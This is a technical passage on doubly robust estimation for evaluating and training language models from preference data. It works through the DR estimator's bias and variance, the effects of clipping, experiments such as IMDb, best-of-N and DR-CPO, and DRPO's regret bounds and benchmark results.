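which is exactly right. The same happens for any sample that contains both responses. The estimated propensities correct for the accidental surplus of B, whereas the true ones treat it as representative.

This works because each response occurs several times and the estimate comes from the same sample as the average. In preference data, however, almost every response occurs only once. With two responses per prompt, the observed frequency of each is one half, so dividing by it gives weights proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)$. These are the raw weights of WPO, which do not correct for the behavior policy.

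A fitted model shares information between responses and could keep some of the benefit if it is correctly specified and has few parameters relative to the data. A fine-tuned language model with billions of parameters meets neither condition. Fitting the propensities on separate data, as is recommended for doubly robust estimation, also removes the benefit, because the estimates no longer reflect chance variation in the sample they are used to correct.

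Huh and Seo warn that errors in estimated propensities directly affect the accuracy of their estimator, and that its optimality guarantee generally holds only when the propensities are known. They estimate propensities with logistic regressions over 6 to 26 possible actions and keep every probability above 0.001, whereas a typical 200-token response has a probability far below $10^{-30}$.

Arena's choice of models comes much closer to the favorable case. Its 50 models form 1,225 pairs, and with about 243,000 conversations, each pair has roughly 200 votes on average. Counting pairs within short periods could plausibly work as well as using the site's own probabilities, or better.

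## Combining weights with a reward model's predictions

Errors in the weights usually do less harm when the weights only correct a prediction than when they supply the whole estimate. Xu and colleagues use this approach to estimate total preference, the probability that a response from the target policy beats one from the behavior policy. A preference model predicts the outcome for every prompt, and the weighted votes correct its average error. Statisticians developed such estimators for missing data and medical treatments, where the propensity is the probability that a patient receives the treatment.

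### Three estimators of total preference

Leaving the prompt out of the notation, total preference is

$$T(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\big].$$

The dataset contains $n$ pairs $(y_i,y'_i)$, drawn independently from the behavior policy, and a vote $z_i$ for each pair, which is 1 if $y_i$ won and 0 if $y'_i$ won.

The *direct method* relies on a fitted preference model $\hat p$. For each prompt, the developer samples new responses from the target policy and averages their predicted chances of beating the two recorded responses:

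$$\hat T_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat p(y\succ y_i)+\hat p(y\succ y'_i)\big].$$

This method needs no propensities, because the recorded responses already come from the behavior policy, and its estimate varies little from sample to sample. But an average error in $\hat p$ directly biases the estimate, and using more prompts doesn't remove that bias.

The *importance-sampling estimator* uses the votes and no preference model. With $\hat w=\pi/\hat\mu$ for the importance weight under the estimated behavior policy $\hat\mu$, it is

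$$\hat T_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat w(y_i)\,z_i+\hat w(y'_i)\,(1-z_i)\big].$$

Each pair appears in two terms. In the first, $y_i$ stands in for a response from the target policy and is compared with $y'_i$, and in the second they swap roles. In each term, only the response that stands in for one from the target policy needs a weight.

The *doubly robust estimator* adds a weighted average of the preference model's errors to the direct method:

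$$\hat T_{\text{DR}}=\hat T_{\text{DM}}+\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat w(y_i)\big(z_i-\hat p(y_i\succ y'_i)\big)+\hat w(y'_i)\big(1-z_i-\hat p(y'_i\succ y_i)\big)\Big].$$

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) describes the weighted term as a bias correction for the outcome model.

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues built such an estimator from human comparisons before Xu and colleagues did. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024), they estimate how often the response that a policy ranks first in a list is also the one people like best. They also derive a direct method, an importance-weighted estimator and a doubly robust one. Because people's choice depends on which responses are in the list and not on their order, Bhargava and colleagues also weight whole sets of responses instead of ordered lists, which lowers the variance.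 In simulations with seven possible responses per prompt and a correct preference model, the doubly robust estimator for sets had the smallest error, followed by the ordinary doubly robust estimator. Their propensities require a sum over all possible responses, so for a language model they suggest keeping only the most frequent ones.

### Why one correct model is enough

Consider one order of the pair, with $y$ as the stand-in and $y'$ as its opponent. The other order works the same way. Assume that the developer fitted $\hat p$ and $\hat\mu$ on other data.

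Suppose first that the preference model is correct, so $\hat p=p^*$. Then the direct method's estimate equals $T(\pi)$ on average. For any two recorded responses, the vote equals 1 with probability $p^*(y\succ y')$, so the error $z-\hat p(y\succ y')$ averages to zero. Multiplying the error by $\hat w(y)$ doesn't change that, because the weight depends on the text and not on the vote. The correction therefore averages to zero, however wrong the propensities are.

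Now suppose that the propensities are correct, so $\hat w=\pi/\mu$, and let $\hat p$ be anything. The importance-weighting identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\hat w(y)\,\hat p(y\succ y')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat p(y\succ y')\big].$$

The correction subtracts the left side, and the right side is the direct method, so the two cancel and leave the weighted votes. By the same identity, the weighted votes average to $T(\pi)$.

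### An example with two responses

Let the behavior policy give A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and let the target policy reverse them. People prefer B to A with probability 0.7, and two copies of the same response split the votes evenly. The true total preference is

$$0.2\times0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.2\times0.3+0.8\times0.8\times0.7+0.8\times0.2\times0.5=0.62.$$

If the preference model always predicts 0.5, the direct method gives 0.50. In the 32 percent of pairs that contain one A and one B, B's win rate is 0.2 higher than predicted and A's is 0.2 lower. The correct weights are 0.25 for A and 4 for B, so the correction is $\tfrac12\times0.32\times(4-0.25)\times0.2=0.12$. Adding this to 0.50 recovers 0.62.

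If the developer wrongly assumes the behavior policy is (0.5, 0.5), the weights become 0.4 and 1.6 and the correction shrinks to 0.038. With correct propensities but weights clipped at 2.5, the correction is 0.072. The standard errors in the table are for 1,000 pairs.

| Estimator | Preference model | Weights of A and B | Large-sample value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Always 0.5 | – | 0.500 | 0 |
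| Direct method | Correct | – | 0.620 | 0.002 |
| Importance sampling | – | 0.25 and 4 | 0.620 | 0.026 |
| Importance sampling | – | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.358 | 0.008 |
| Doubly robust | Always 0.5 | 0.25 and 4 | 0.620 | 0.016 |
| Doubly robust | Correct | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.620 | 0.005 |
| Doubly robust | Correct | 0.25 and 4 | 0.620 | 0.015 |
| Doubly robust | Always 0.5 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.538 | 0.005 |
| Doubly robust | Always 0.5 | 0.25 and 2.5 | 0.572 | 0.010 |

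With the wrong behavior policy, importance sampling alone gives 0.358 because the weights average 0.64 instead of 1, which lowers the whole estimate. In the doubly robust estimate, the low weights shrink only the correction term. When the weights are correct, even the useless preference model helps, because centering the votes at 0.5 cuts the standard error from 0.026 to 0.016.

When both models are correct, using each pair in both orders instead of only one cuts the doubly robust estimator's variance by two thirds, to 0.239 per pair.

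Xu and colleagues write the correction in a shorter form, as half the difference between the two weights times $z_i-\hat p(y_i\succ y'_i)$. The two forms agree if the predictions for the two orders always add up to 1, which the Bradley–Terry model guarantees. A language model judge that favors whichever response comes first breaks this condition. Suppose it gives the first response a 60 percent chance of being preferred in every comparison. The shorter form then converges to 0.72 in the example, even with perfect weights, while the longer form still converges to 0.62. When Xu and colleagues train a policy, they add every pair to the dataset a second time with the order swapped. This avoids the problem if the code computes a separate prediction for each order.

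### When both models are wrong

The large-sample bias of the doubly robust estimator has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat T_{\text{DR}}\big]-T(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[\big(w(y)-\hat w(y)\big)\big(\hat p(y\succ y')-p^*(y\succ y')\big)\Big].$$

Here $w=\pi/\mu$ is the true weight. The bias is an average of products, so it is zero if either factor is zero everywhere. It can also be small when both models are poor, if their errors occur on different responses.

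Xu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the mean squared error. Let $e_p$ be the root mean squared error of the preference model and $e_\mu$ that of the ratio $\hat\mu/\mu$, whose correct value is 1. Then

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{V}{n}+O\!\left(\frac{e_p}{n}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{e_\mu}{n}\right)+O\big(e_p^2\,e_\mu^2\big).$$

The first term is the variance when both models are correct, and the next two are the extra variance from errors in either model. These three terms go to zero as data accumulate. The last term is the squared bias, which more votes reduce only if they also improve one of the models. The constants hidden in the $O$ terms grow with the largest weight.

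The product form makes the estimator sound safer than it is, because $e_\mu$ measures the relative error in the probability of a whole response. Suppose the estimated propensities are all too small by the same factor, so that every weight is $c$ times too large. The correction is then $c$ times too large as well, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat T_{\text{DR}}\big]-T(\pi)=-(c-1)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\hat T_{\text{DM}}\big]-T(\pi)\Big).$$

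The correction reduces the bias only if $c$ is between 0 and 2. In the earlier example, with an error of 0.01 nats per token over 300 tokens, $c$ is about 20, so if the direct method's estimate is 1 percentage point too high, the doubly robust estimate is 19 points too low.

### Efficiency and cross-fitting

The variance $V/n$ is the *semiparametric efficiency bound*. No well-behaved estimator can have a lower variance in large samples without further assumptions about people's preferences or the behavior policy. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimator reaches the bound when both errors shrink toward zero and their product shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This condition is met if each error shrinks slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 pairs, that rate corresponds to errors of around 0.1, which a preference model can achieve but which is very hard to achieve for the propensity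 of a long text.

The bound applies to a developer who has to learn the preferences from the votes. In the two-response example, the lowest standard error it allows is 0.015 for 1,000 pairs. Someone who already knew the true preferences could use the direct method and get a standard error of 0.002, and the correction would only add noise to their estimate.

The bound also assumes the pairs are independent. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) studies related estimators for grouped data and finds that strong correlation within groups can make the estimate converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. Many votes from the same few annotators could have this effect.

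Both halves of the proof assume that the developer fitted the two models on data other than the votes used to compute the correction. If a reward model has memorized its training votes, its errors on those votes are close to zero, so the correction disappears and the doubly robust estimator becomes the direct method, with the same bias. *Cross-fitting* prevents this while still using the whole dataset. The developer splits the dataset into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them, computes the correction on the fifth, and repeats the process until every part has been used for the correction. For language models this means training five reward models and possibly five imitations of the behavior policy. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that both models come from an outside source.

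### The IMDb experiment

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator in a setting where they could compute the right answer. They fine-tuned a language model on 25,000 IMDb movie reviews and had it write two completions for each prompt, which was the first five words of a review. A sentiment classifier provided the true score of each completion. They used the Bradley–Terry model to convert these scores into preference probabilities, then drew the votes from those probabilities and trained a target policy on the votes with DPO. To find the target policy's true total preference over the fine-tuned model, they generated completions from both for 25,000 new prompts and averaged the true preference probabilities, which gave 0.681.

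The estimator ran in four versions. The correct preference model was the classifier itself, and the wrong one returned a random number between 0 and 1. The correct behavior policy was the fine-tuned model, and the wrong one was the same model before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues clipped the weights at 100 when the behavior policy was correct and at 40 when it was wrong. These are the mean squared errors for a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B:

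| Pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong behavior policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

At 3,000 pairs, the error is much smaller with one correct model than with none, and smaller still with both. A version of the experiment with 125 million parameters showed a similar pattern over 500 simulations. The theory also predicts that the error should keep falling toward zero in the first three rows, but in the second row it barely falls after 2,000 pairs.

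A squared bias of 0.015 plus a variance of $5/n$ gives 0.025, 0.020, 0.0175 and 0.0167, which fits the second row well. This implies a bias of about 0.12 that more votes don't reduce. Xu and colleagues don't state a separate true value for the 7-billion-parameter policy. If it is also near 0.681, the random preference model is 0.18 too low before correction, and the weighted votes close only about a third of that gap.

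Clipping most likely explains the floor in the second row. Correct propensities make the estimator unbiased whatever the preference model predicts, but only if the weights are unclipped. Clipping makes the weights wrong, so in the second row both models are effectively wrong. The top row has the same cap but no floor, as the bias formula implies, because the preference model's errors there average zero.

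A bias of this size is also plausible, because DPO can easily move a policy to a KL divergence of about 7 nats from the behavior policy. At that distance, a cap of 100 discards two-thirds of the target policy's probability if the target policy's advantage is spread evenly over its responses and the log weights are roughly normal.

The experiment doesn't prove this, because it didn't vary the cap or record the weights. The "correct" propensities would also be slightly wrong if the sampling settings changed the token probabilities during generation and the weights didn't account for that change. Repeating the second row with caps of 10, 100 and 1,000 would show whether the floor depends on the cap.

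Removing the cap probably wouldn't fix the estimate. At a distance of 7 nats, nearly a third of the target policy's output has weights above 6,000, and 3,000 pairs contain only 6,000 responses. Most datasets of that size would include none of these high-weight responses, and the occasional one that did would produce an extreme estimate. The errors would cancel only on average over many datasets.

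The third row shows how much error the correction adds when the preference model is already right. Each prompt then contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the direct method's estimate, so its mean squared error at 3,000 pairs is at most 0.25/3,000, or 0.00008. Adding a correction with the wrong behavior policy raises the error to 0.0084, at least 100 times as much. Even with the correct behavior policy, the error rises to 0.0004.

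The two guarantees are far from equal in practice. A good preference model reduces the error even when the weights are bad, though bad weights add a lot of noise. Good propensities correct for a bad preference model only if the two policies are close enough to keep the weights moderate. A random preference model is an extreme test, and a better model would leave less error for the weights to correct. In the two-response example with weights clipped at 2.5, a model that gives B a 60 percent chance of being preferred to A yields 0.596, which halves the remaining error.

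### Evaluations with known or bounded weights

The most dependable uses of doubly robust estimation for language models don't rely on the probabilities of texts. The simplest is a human audit of automatic ratings. A language model rates $N$ responses, people rate a random subset of $m$, and the weighted differences between the human and automatic ratings correct the automatic average. Because the evaluator draws the subset at random, each response's propensity to be rated by people is exactly $m/N$.

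*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) works out how many human ratings this saves. If the automatic ratings explain a share $R^2$ of the variance in the human ones, matching the precision of $n^*$ human ratings requires

$$\frac1N+(1-R^2)\left(\frac1m-\frac1N\right)=\frac{1}{n^*}.$$

With $R^2=0.7$ and 2,000 automatic ratings, 65 human ratings give as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone. Unlimited automatic ratings would reduce the number of human ratings needed only to 60, because the remaining uncertainty is about the judge's errors, which only people can measure.

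*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) uses the same idea to rank models. A classifier predicts from the prompt which of two models will win, and the predictions are then corrected using the observed votes, with inverse-probability weights like those in Chatbot Arena's own ranking. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the correction reduced the error of the estimated win rates from 0.38 to 0.15. The nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 94 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for uncorrected predictions. On about 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with 20 models, the two methods gave similar scores, but the uncorrected intervals had almost no width.

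The method is doubly robust for average win rates but not for every score it covers. Bradley–Terry scores depend on the log-odds of winning, which the correction approximates with a straight line. Suppose a model wins 80 percent of its comparisons, a log-odds of 1.39, but the classifier always predicts 50 percent. The corrected estimate then converges to 1.20, even if the selection probabilities are known exactly. Frauen and colleagues therefore require a classifier that becomes accurate as data accumulate. They include an automatic judge's verdict among its inputs, so that the classifier can learn to ignore a bad judge. They also warn that the estimates become unstable when some pairs of models are very unlikely to appear.

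Best-of-$N$ selection is the only change of policy in these examples that alters which texts appear, but its weights are still manageable. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how accurate a model would be if it drew $N$ answers and returned the one with the highest score. The data contain one ordinary answer per prompt, marked correct or incorrect. If an answer scores higher than a share $F$ of the model's other answers, the earlier formula for best-of-$N$ selection gives it an importance weight of about $N F^{N-1}$. The probability of the text cancels, and the developer can estimate $F$ by drawing and scoring more answers from the model, so the method works even for a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

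Although no weight exceeds $N$, the weights can still vary too much. For $N=256$, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of about 20 and one at the 95th has a weight of 0.0005, so nearly all the information comes from the top few percent of answers. The formula implies an effective sample size of about 31 for 3,973 prompts, and Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25 on the GSM8K math problems.

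The experiments paired each of three language models with two scoring models. At $N=256$, the doubly robust estimator had almost no bias, and its root mean squared error was between 0.04 and 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for importance weighting alone. The direct method had a lower error than the doubly robust estimator in all six combinations, ranging from 0.01 to 0.10, because its predictions happened to be fairly accurate and it avoided the noise of the weights. But its nominal 95 percent intervals never contained the true accuracy, while the doubly robust intervals did so 75 to 90 percent of the time. In a simulation with deliberately bad predictions, the direct method's bias reached 0.37, while the doubly robust estimator's stayed at 0.003.

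A developer can use these estimates to choose $N$, since too large an $N$ favors answers that the scoring model mistakenly rates highly. Schweisthal and colleagues pick the $N$ whose improvement over a single answer has the highest lower confidence bound, and they keep $N=1$ if no bound is positive. In large samples, this rule should choose a harmful $N$ at most 5 percent of the time. On separate test problems, the $N$ chosen with the weaker scoring model proved harmful in 12 percent of runs for Llama 3.2 3B and 14 percent for Qwen3.5 4B. Allowing $N=512$ raised these rates to 24 and 33 percent, as the effective sample size fell to about 10.

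## Training a policy on the doubly robust objective

A developer who can estimate a policy's quality can also train the policy to maximize that estimate. Training requires more of the estimator than evaluation does, because optimization favors policies whose quality the estimator overestimates.

### Texts with numerical ratings

An early doubly robust training method for language models used ratings of single texts instead of comparisons. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Victoria Lin, Eli Ben-Michael and Louis-Philippe Morency introduce causal preference optimization (CPO), which maximizes an importance-weighted average of readers' ratings. Its doubly robust form, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model $\hat g$ that predicts the rating of any text. With $u_i$ for the rating of text $y_i$, DR-CPO maximizes

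$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\hat\mu(y_i)}\big(u_i-\hat g(y_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\pi(\tilde y_j)}{\pi_0(\tilde y_j)}\,\hat g(\tilde y_j).$$

The first sum is the weighted correction and the second is the direct method. The direct method also needs weights here because the texts $\tilde y_j$ come from a fixed pre-trained model $\pi_0$. Using a fixed model means the developer doesn't have to generate new texts after every update, but the second sum becomes unreliable if the policy moves far from $\pi_0$.

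The method is called causal because it is meant to learn which texts cause high ratings. On a website where readers choose what to read, people who seek out hateful posts may also rate them highly, and a model trained on these ratings could learn that hateful posts are good. Assigning texts to readers at random removes this confounding.

Lin and colleagues argue that random assignment also makes the propensities known. If each reader gets one of $n$ texts with equal probability, every text has a propensity of $1/n$. But this is the probability of showing a reader a text that already exists. With $\hat\mu=1/n$, the CPO objective becomes $\sum_i\pi(y_i)\,u_i$, and the policy that maximizes it always produces the highest-rated text in the corpus. The overlap condition also fails because a language model gives positive probability to texts outside the corpus.

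In their experiments, Lin and colleagues instead estimate the propensities with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on the dataset's texts. This is more sensible, but it no longer guarantees that the propensities are correct.

They trained Llama 2 7B on two datasets. Hate Speech contains comments from Reddit and Gab that annotators labeled as hateful or not. Hong Kong contains short texts about the 2019–2020 protests, and readers rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. The table splits each policy's estimated reward into the two parts of the objective.

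| Dataset and training method | Outcome model's prediction | Weighted correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech, fine-tuning only | 0.242 | −0.024 | 0.219 |
| Hate Speech, outcome model only | 0.249 | −0.006 | 0.244 |
| Hate Speech, CPO | 0.242 | −0.012 | 0.230 |
| Hate Speech, DR-CPO | 0.250 | −0.005 | 0.245 |
| Hong Kong, fine-tuning only | 24.76 | −0.26 | 24.51 |
| Hong Kong, outcome model only | 25.01 | −2.75 | 22.26 |
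| Hong Kong, CPO | 24.72 | 1.25 | 25.97 |
| Hong Kong, DR-CPO | 24.89 | 0.27 | 25.16 |

On Hong Kong, the policy trained on the outcome model alone gets the highest prediction and the lowest total. Overoptimization should produce this pattern, and the correction detects it. However, the totals are not independent evidence for DR-CPO, because DR-CPO maximizes the same kind of estimate.

GPT-4 also compared the policies' texts on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On Hate Speech, DR-CPO significantly outperformed fine-tuning and the outcome model alone, but its lead over CPO fell just short of significance. On Hong Kong, CPO outperformed DR-CPO. Lin and colleagues suggest that the Hong Kong outcome model, a linear regression on word categories, added more noise than information. On 200 Hong Kong pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another, but agreement was low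 in both cases (Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 and 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

To test robustness to confounding, Lin and colleagues trained the outcome model on Hong Kong ratings with the sign reversed, so that a rating of 60 became −60, but kept the correct ratings for the weighted correction. The policy trained on the outcome model alone got significantly worse, while the policy trained with DR-CPO got better.

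Double robustness predicts no change, so it doesn't explain the improvement, and Lin and colleagues don't offer an explanation. The reversed model may predict negative ratings for all texts. Training would then lower the probability of text from the pre-trained model and raise the probability of every text in the dataset, which may help whatever the ratings are. The experiment also tests only half of double robustness, because it has no run with deliberately wrong propensities.

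### One update of DRPO

Lin and colleagues left paired comparisons to future work. Xu and colleagues train on them with DRPO, which maximizes the doubly robust estimate of total preference minus a KL penalty:

$$\hat T_{\text{DR}}(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

One model serves as both the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the estimated behavior policy $\hat\mu$. The preference model $\hat p$ stays fixed during training. For a prompt with logged responses $y$ and $y'$ and a vote $z$, an update goes as follows:

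1. Sample two or three fresh responses $y^*$ from the current policy.
2. Use the preference model to predict each fresh response's chance of beating the logged response $y'$.
3. Compute the importance weight of $y$, clip it to the range from 0.04 to 2.5, and multiply it by the preference model's error on the logged pair, $z-\hat p(y\succ y')$.
4. Estimate the KL penalty from the fresh responses.
5. Take a gradient step on the loss

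$$-\frac12\Big\{\overline{\hat p(y^*\succ y')\,\log\pi(y^*\mid x)}+\mathrm{sg}\big[\mathrm{clip}(\hat w(y))\,(z-\hat p(y\succ y'))\big]\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big\}+\beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The bar denotes an average over the fresh responses, and sg stops the gradient through the bracketed quantity, as WPO does for its weights. The dataset also contains a copy of each pair with $y$ and $y'$ swapped.

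Suppose that $y$ won and that the preference model had given it a 60 percent chance. The importance weights are 3 for $y$ and 0.01 for $y'$. Three fresh responses have predicted chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of beating $y'$. Leaving out a common factor of one half, the coefficients on their log-probabilities are a third of those chances, or 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Clipping lowers the winner's weight to 2.5, so its coefficient is $2.5\times0.4=1.0$ instead of 1.2. In the swapped copy, clipping raises the loser's weight to 0.04, so its coefficient is $-0.04\times0.4=-0.016$ instead of $-0.004$.

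All three fresh responses get positive coefficients, even the one that would probably lose. This works on average, because better responses get larger coefficients and the probabilities must sum to one. But it is noisier than subtracting the average score first, as GRPO does.

At the start of training on summaries, the policy is a copy of $\hat\mu$, so every weight is 1. At that point, the DRPO correction raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's with equal strength, like a DPO update. The strength depends on the error of the fixed preference model, whereas in DPO it depends on how wrongly the current policy orders the pair.

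### What the loss maximizes

Without clipping, the importance weight satisfies $\nabla \hat w(y)=\hat w(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, so stopping the gradient through the weight and differentiating $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ instead gives the same update for the correction as differentiating the weight.

Clipping changes the objective. The clipped update is the gradient of an objective in which the following function replaces the weight $w$:

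$$F(w)=\begin{cases}0.04\,\big(1+\ln\frac{w}{0.04}\big) & w<0.04\\[2pt] w & 0.04\le w\le 2.5\\[2pt] 2.5\,\big(1+\ln\frac{w}{2.5}\big) & w>2.5.\end{cases}$$

A response with a weight of 20 counts as 7.7. As a response's probability goes to zero, $F$ goes to minus infinity. The error $z-\hat p$ is negative for a losing response, so the objective can grow without limit as the policy makes that response less likely. Le Roux and colleagues identified this problem for any positive floor on the weights of negatively rewarded responses. The KL penalty in the DRPO objective doesn't prevent it, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ stays finite when one response's probability goes to zero. A short training run may stop before this does damage.

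How much of the correction remains after clipping depends on how far apart the policies are. In the earlier example of a 100-token response with independent tokens and a typical difference of 20 percent per token, about a third of logged responses fall outside the clipping range under the log-normal approximation. The clipped weights average 0.48 instead of 1, so the correction has roughly half its intended strength.

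As in the IMDb test, clipping preserves only half of double robustness. The method is still guaranteed to give the right answer if the preference model is correct, but not if only the propensities are correct.

The published loss departs from the theory in other ways:

- It averages over the doubled dataset but keeps the factor of one half. This halves the preference terms relative to the penalty, so a $\beta$ of 0.04 acts like 0.08 in the original objective.
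- The penalty estimate, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1-\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$, equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on average. But differentiating it with the fresh responses held fixed gives, on average, the gradient of the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$.
- The theorems assume separate data for the preference model, but Xu and colleagues trained all preference models on the same dataset and describe no cross-fitting. Memorized votes may therefore weaken the correction further.

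### Comparing the regret bounds

*Regret* is the gap in total preference between the best policy in a given class and the learned one. With $e_p$ and $e_\mu$ for the errors of the preference model and the propensities, as before, Xu and colleagues prove that DRPO's regret is at most of order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+e_\mu\,e_p.$$

Here $v$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) index, a measure of how complex the policy class is. The theorem assumes that $v$ is finite and that the earlier limit of $1/\epsilon$ on the importance weights holds for every policy in the class, but it doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. If either the propensities or the preference model is correct, the last term is zero, and the regret vanishes as data accumulate and $\beta$ shrinks.

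To compare DRPO with PPO and DPO, Xu and colleagues add the Bradley–Terry assumption and measure the gap in average true reward. They also assume that rewards are bounded and that the policy class contains the best policy. With $e_r$ for the reward model's error, the main terms are:

| Method | From the penalty | From finite data | From estimation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | $\beta$ | $\sqrt{v/n}$ | $e_\mu\,e_r$ |
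| PPO | $\beta$ | $\sqrt{v/n}$ | $e_r$ |
| DPO | $e^{-\bar c/\beta}$ | $\sqrt{v/n}\,/\beta$ | $e_\mu$ |

If both errors are 0.1, they contribute 0.1 to the bounds for PPO and DPO but only 0.01 to the bound for DRPO. When both errors shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, DRPO's bound shrinks faster than the other two.

The hidden constants can reverse this ranking. In the appendix, the error term is $e_\mu e_r/\epsilon$ for DRPO and $e_r/\sqrt\epsilon$ for PPO. If weights can reach 1,000 and the remaining constants are equal, DRPO's term is smaller only when $e_\mu$ is below about 0.03. The estimated probabilities of whole responses would then have to be off by less than about 3 percent on average.

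The finite-data term is also uninformative for large networks. The VC index of a neural network usually grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters. With a billion parameters and 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{v/n}$ is about 100, but regret in total preference can't exceed 1.

DPO's bound needs stronger assumptions. The true reward must be expressible through the policy class, the best response must beat the second best by at least $\bar c$, and the behavior policy must give every possible response a probability above some constant. For long texts, that constant would have to be extremely small.

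The term $e_\mu$ appears in DPO's bound partly because the proof treats the reference policy and the behavior policy as one model. The proof assumes that the policy class fits the true reward relative to the behavior policy, but it analyzes training relative to an estimate of that policy, and this difference produces the error term. DPO itself never estimates the behavior policy. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the data cover all responses, and the policy class is flexible enough for the chosen reference policy, DPO recovers the true reward differences whichever model wrote the responses.

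### Results on summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on the TL;DR summaries and Qwen2.5-1.5B on Anthropic's HH dialogues. They ran DRPO with two kinds of preference model. DRPO-BT converts the scores of PPO's reward model into Bradley–Terry probabilities. DRPO-GPM uses a *general preference model*, which predicts preferences without requiring a single score for each response. GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of responses, shown in random order.

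On summaries, both versions of DRPO beat DPO and PPO by a large margin. On dialogue, DRPO-GPM did best, while DRPO-BT won 57 percent of its comparisons with PPO and roughly matched DPO. The ranking on dialogue did not change at lower sampling temperatures, which make the output less random.

Xu, Ye and colleagues' conference slides, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, list results for more methods. The table shows how often DRPO beat each method on summaries. The last two columns come from AlpacaEval 2, where the models trained on HH answered general instructions.

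| Method | DRPO's win rate against it, TL;DR (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5 | 92.16 | 90.93 |
| rDPO | 65.0 | 86.89 | 85.71 |
| DRPO | – | 86.38 | 84.84 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 85.05 | 84.28 |
| DPO | – | 83.90 | 84.09 |
| RSO | 69.5 | 80.62 | 79.50 |
| IPO | 98.5 | 78.29 | 78.88 |
| ORPO | 57.5 | 75.92 | 53.91 |
| CPO | 90.0 | 73.59 | 71.28 |

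CPO here means contrastive preference optimization, which is unrelated to the causal method of Lin and colleagues. Dr. DPO is the distributionally robust variant of DPO, while rDPO and cDPO allow for flipped labels.

The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against the fine-tuned starting model. Xu and colleagues chose this baseline over the usual one, GPT-4 Turbo, because every method lost to GPT-4 Turbo most of the time. DRPO comes third. With length control, it trails Dr. DPO by 5.8 points and leads plain DPO by 2.5. With 805 prompts, the standard error of each figure is a little over one point, so the lead over DPO could be noise. Xu and colleagues write in the abstract that DRPO is superior to state-of-the-art algorithms, but these results don't support that claim for instructions outside the training data.

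The TL;DR win rates are all multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 comparisons each. If there were 200, the 95 percent interval for the win rate against ORPO would be about 51 to 64 percent. The win rates also partly measure brevity, because GPT-4o-mini, the judge, was instructed to favor the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea. In one published example, it prefers DRPO's one-sentence summary to PPO's, which copies long passages of the original post.

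DRPO's 98.5 percent win rate against IPO is suspiciously high. Xu and colleagues note that with unlimited data IPO maximizes the same objective as DRPO. A better estimator of that objective could explain some advantage, but losing almost every comparison suggests that IPO's training went wrong. Xu and colleagues ran DPO and its variants mostly with default settings, but tuned PPO's KL coefficient and, for dialogue, its learning rate. They say they did not tune DRPO extensively.

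### Where the gains could come from

Besides its weighted correction, DRPO has two advantages over DPO. It samples fresh responses throughout training, and it uses a separate preference model that can score them. PPO has both advantages too, and it shares a reward model with DRPO-BT, so comparing PPO with DRPO-BT is more informative than comparing DRPO with DPO.

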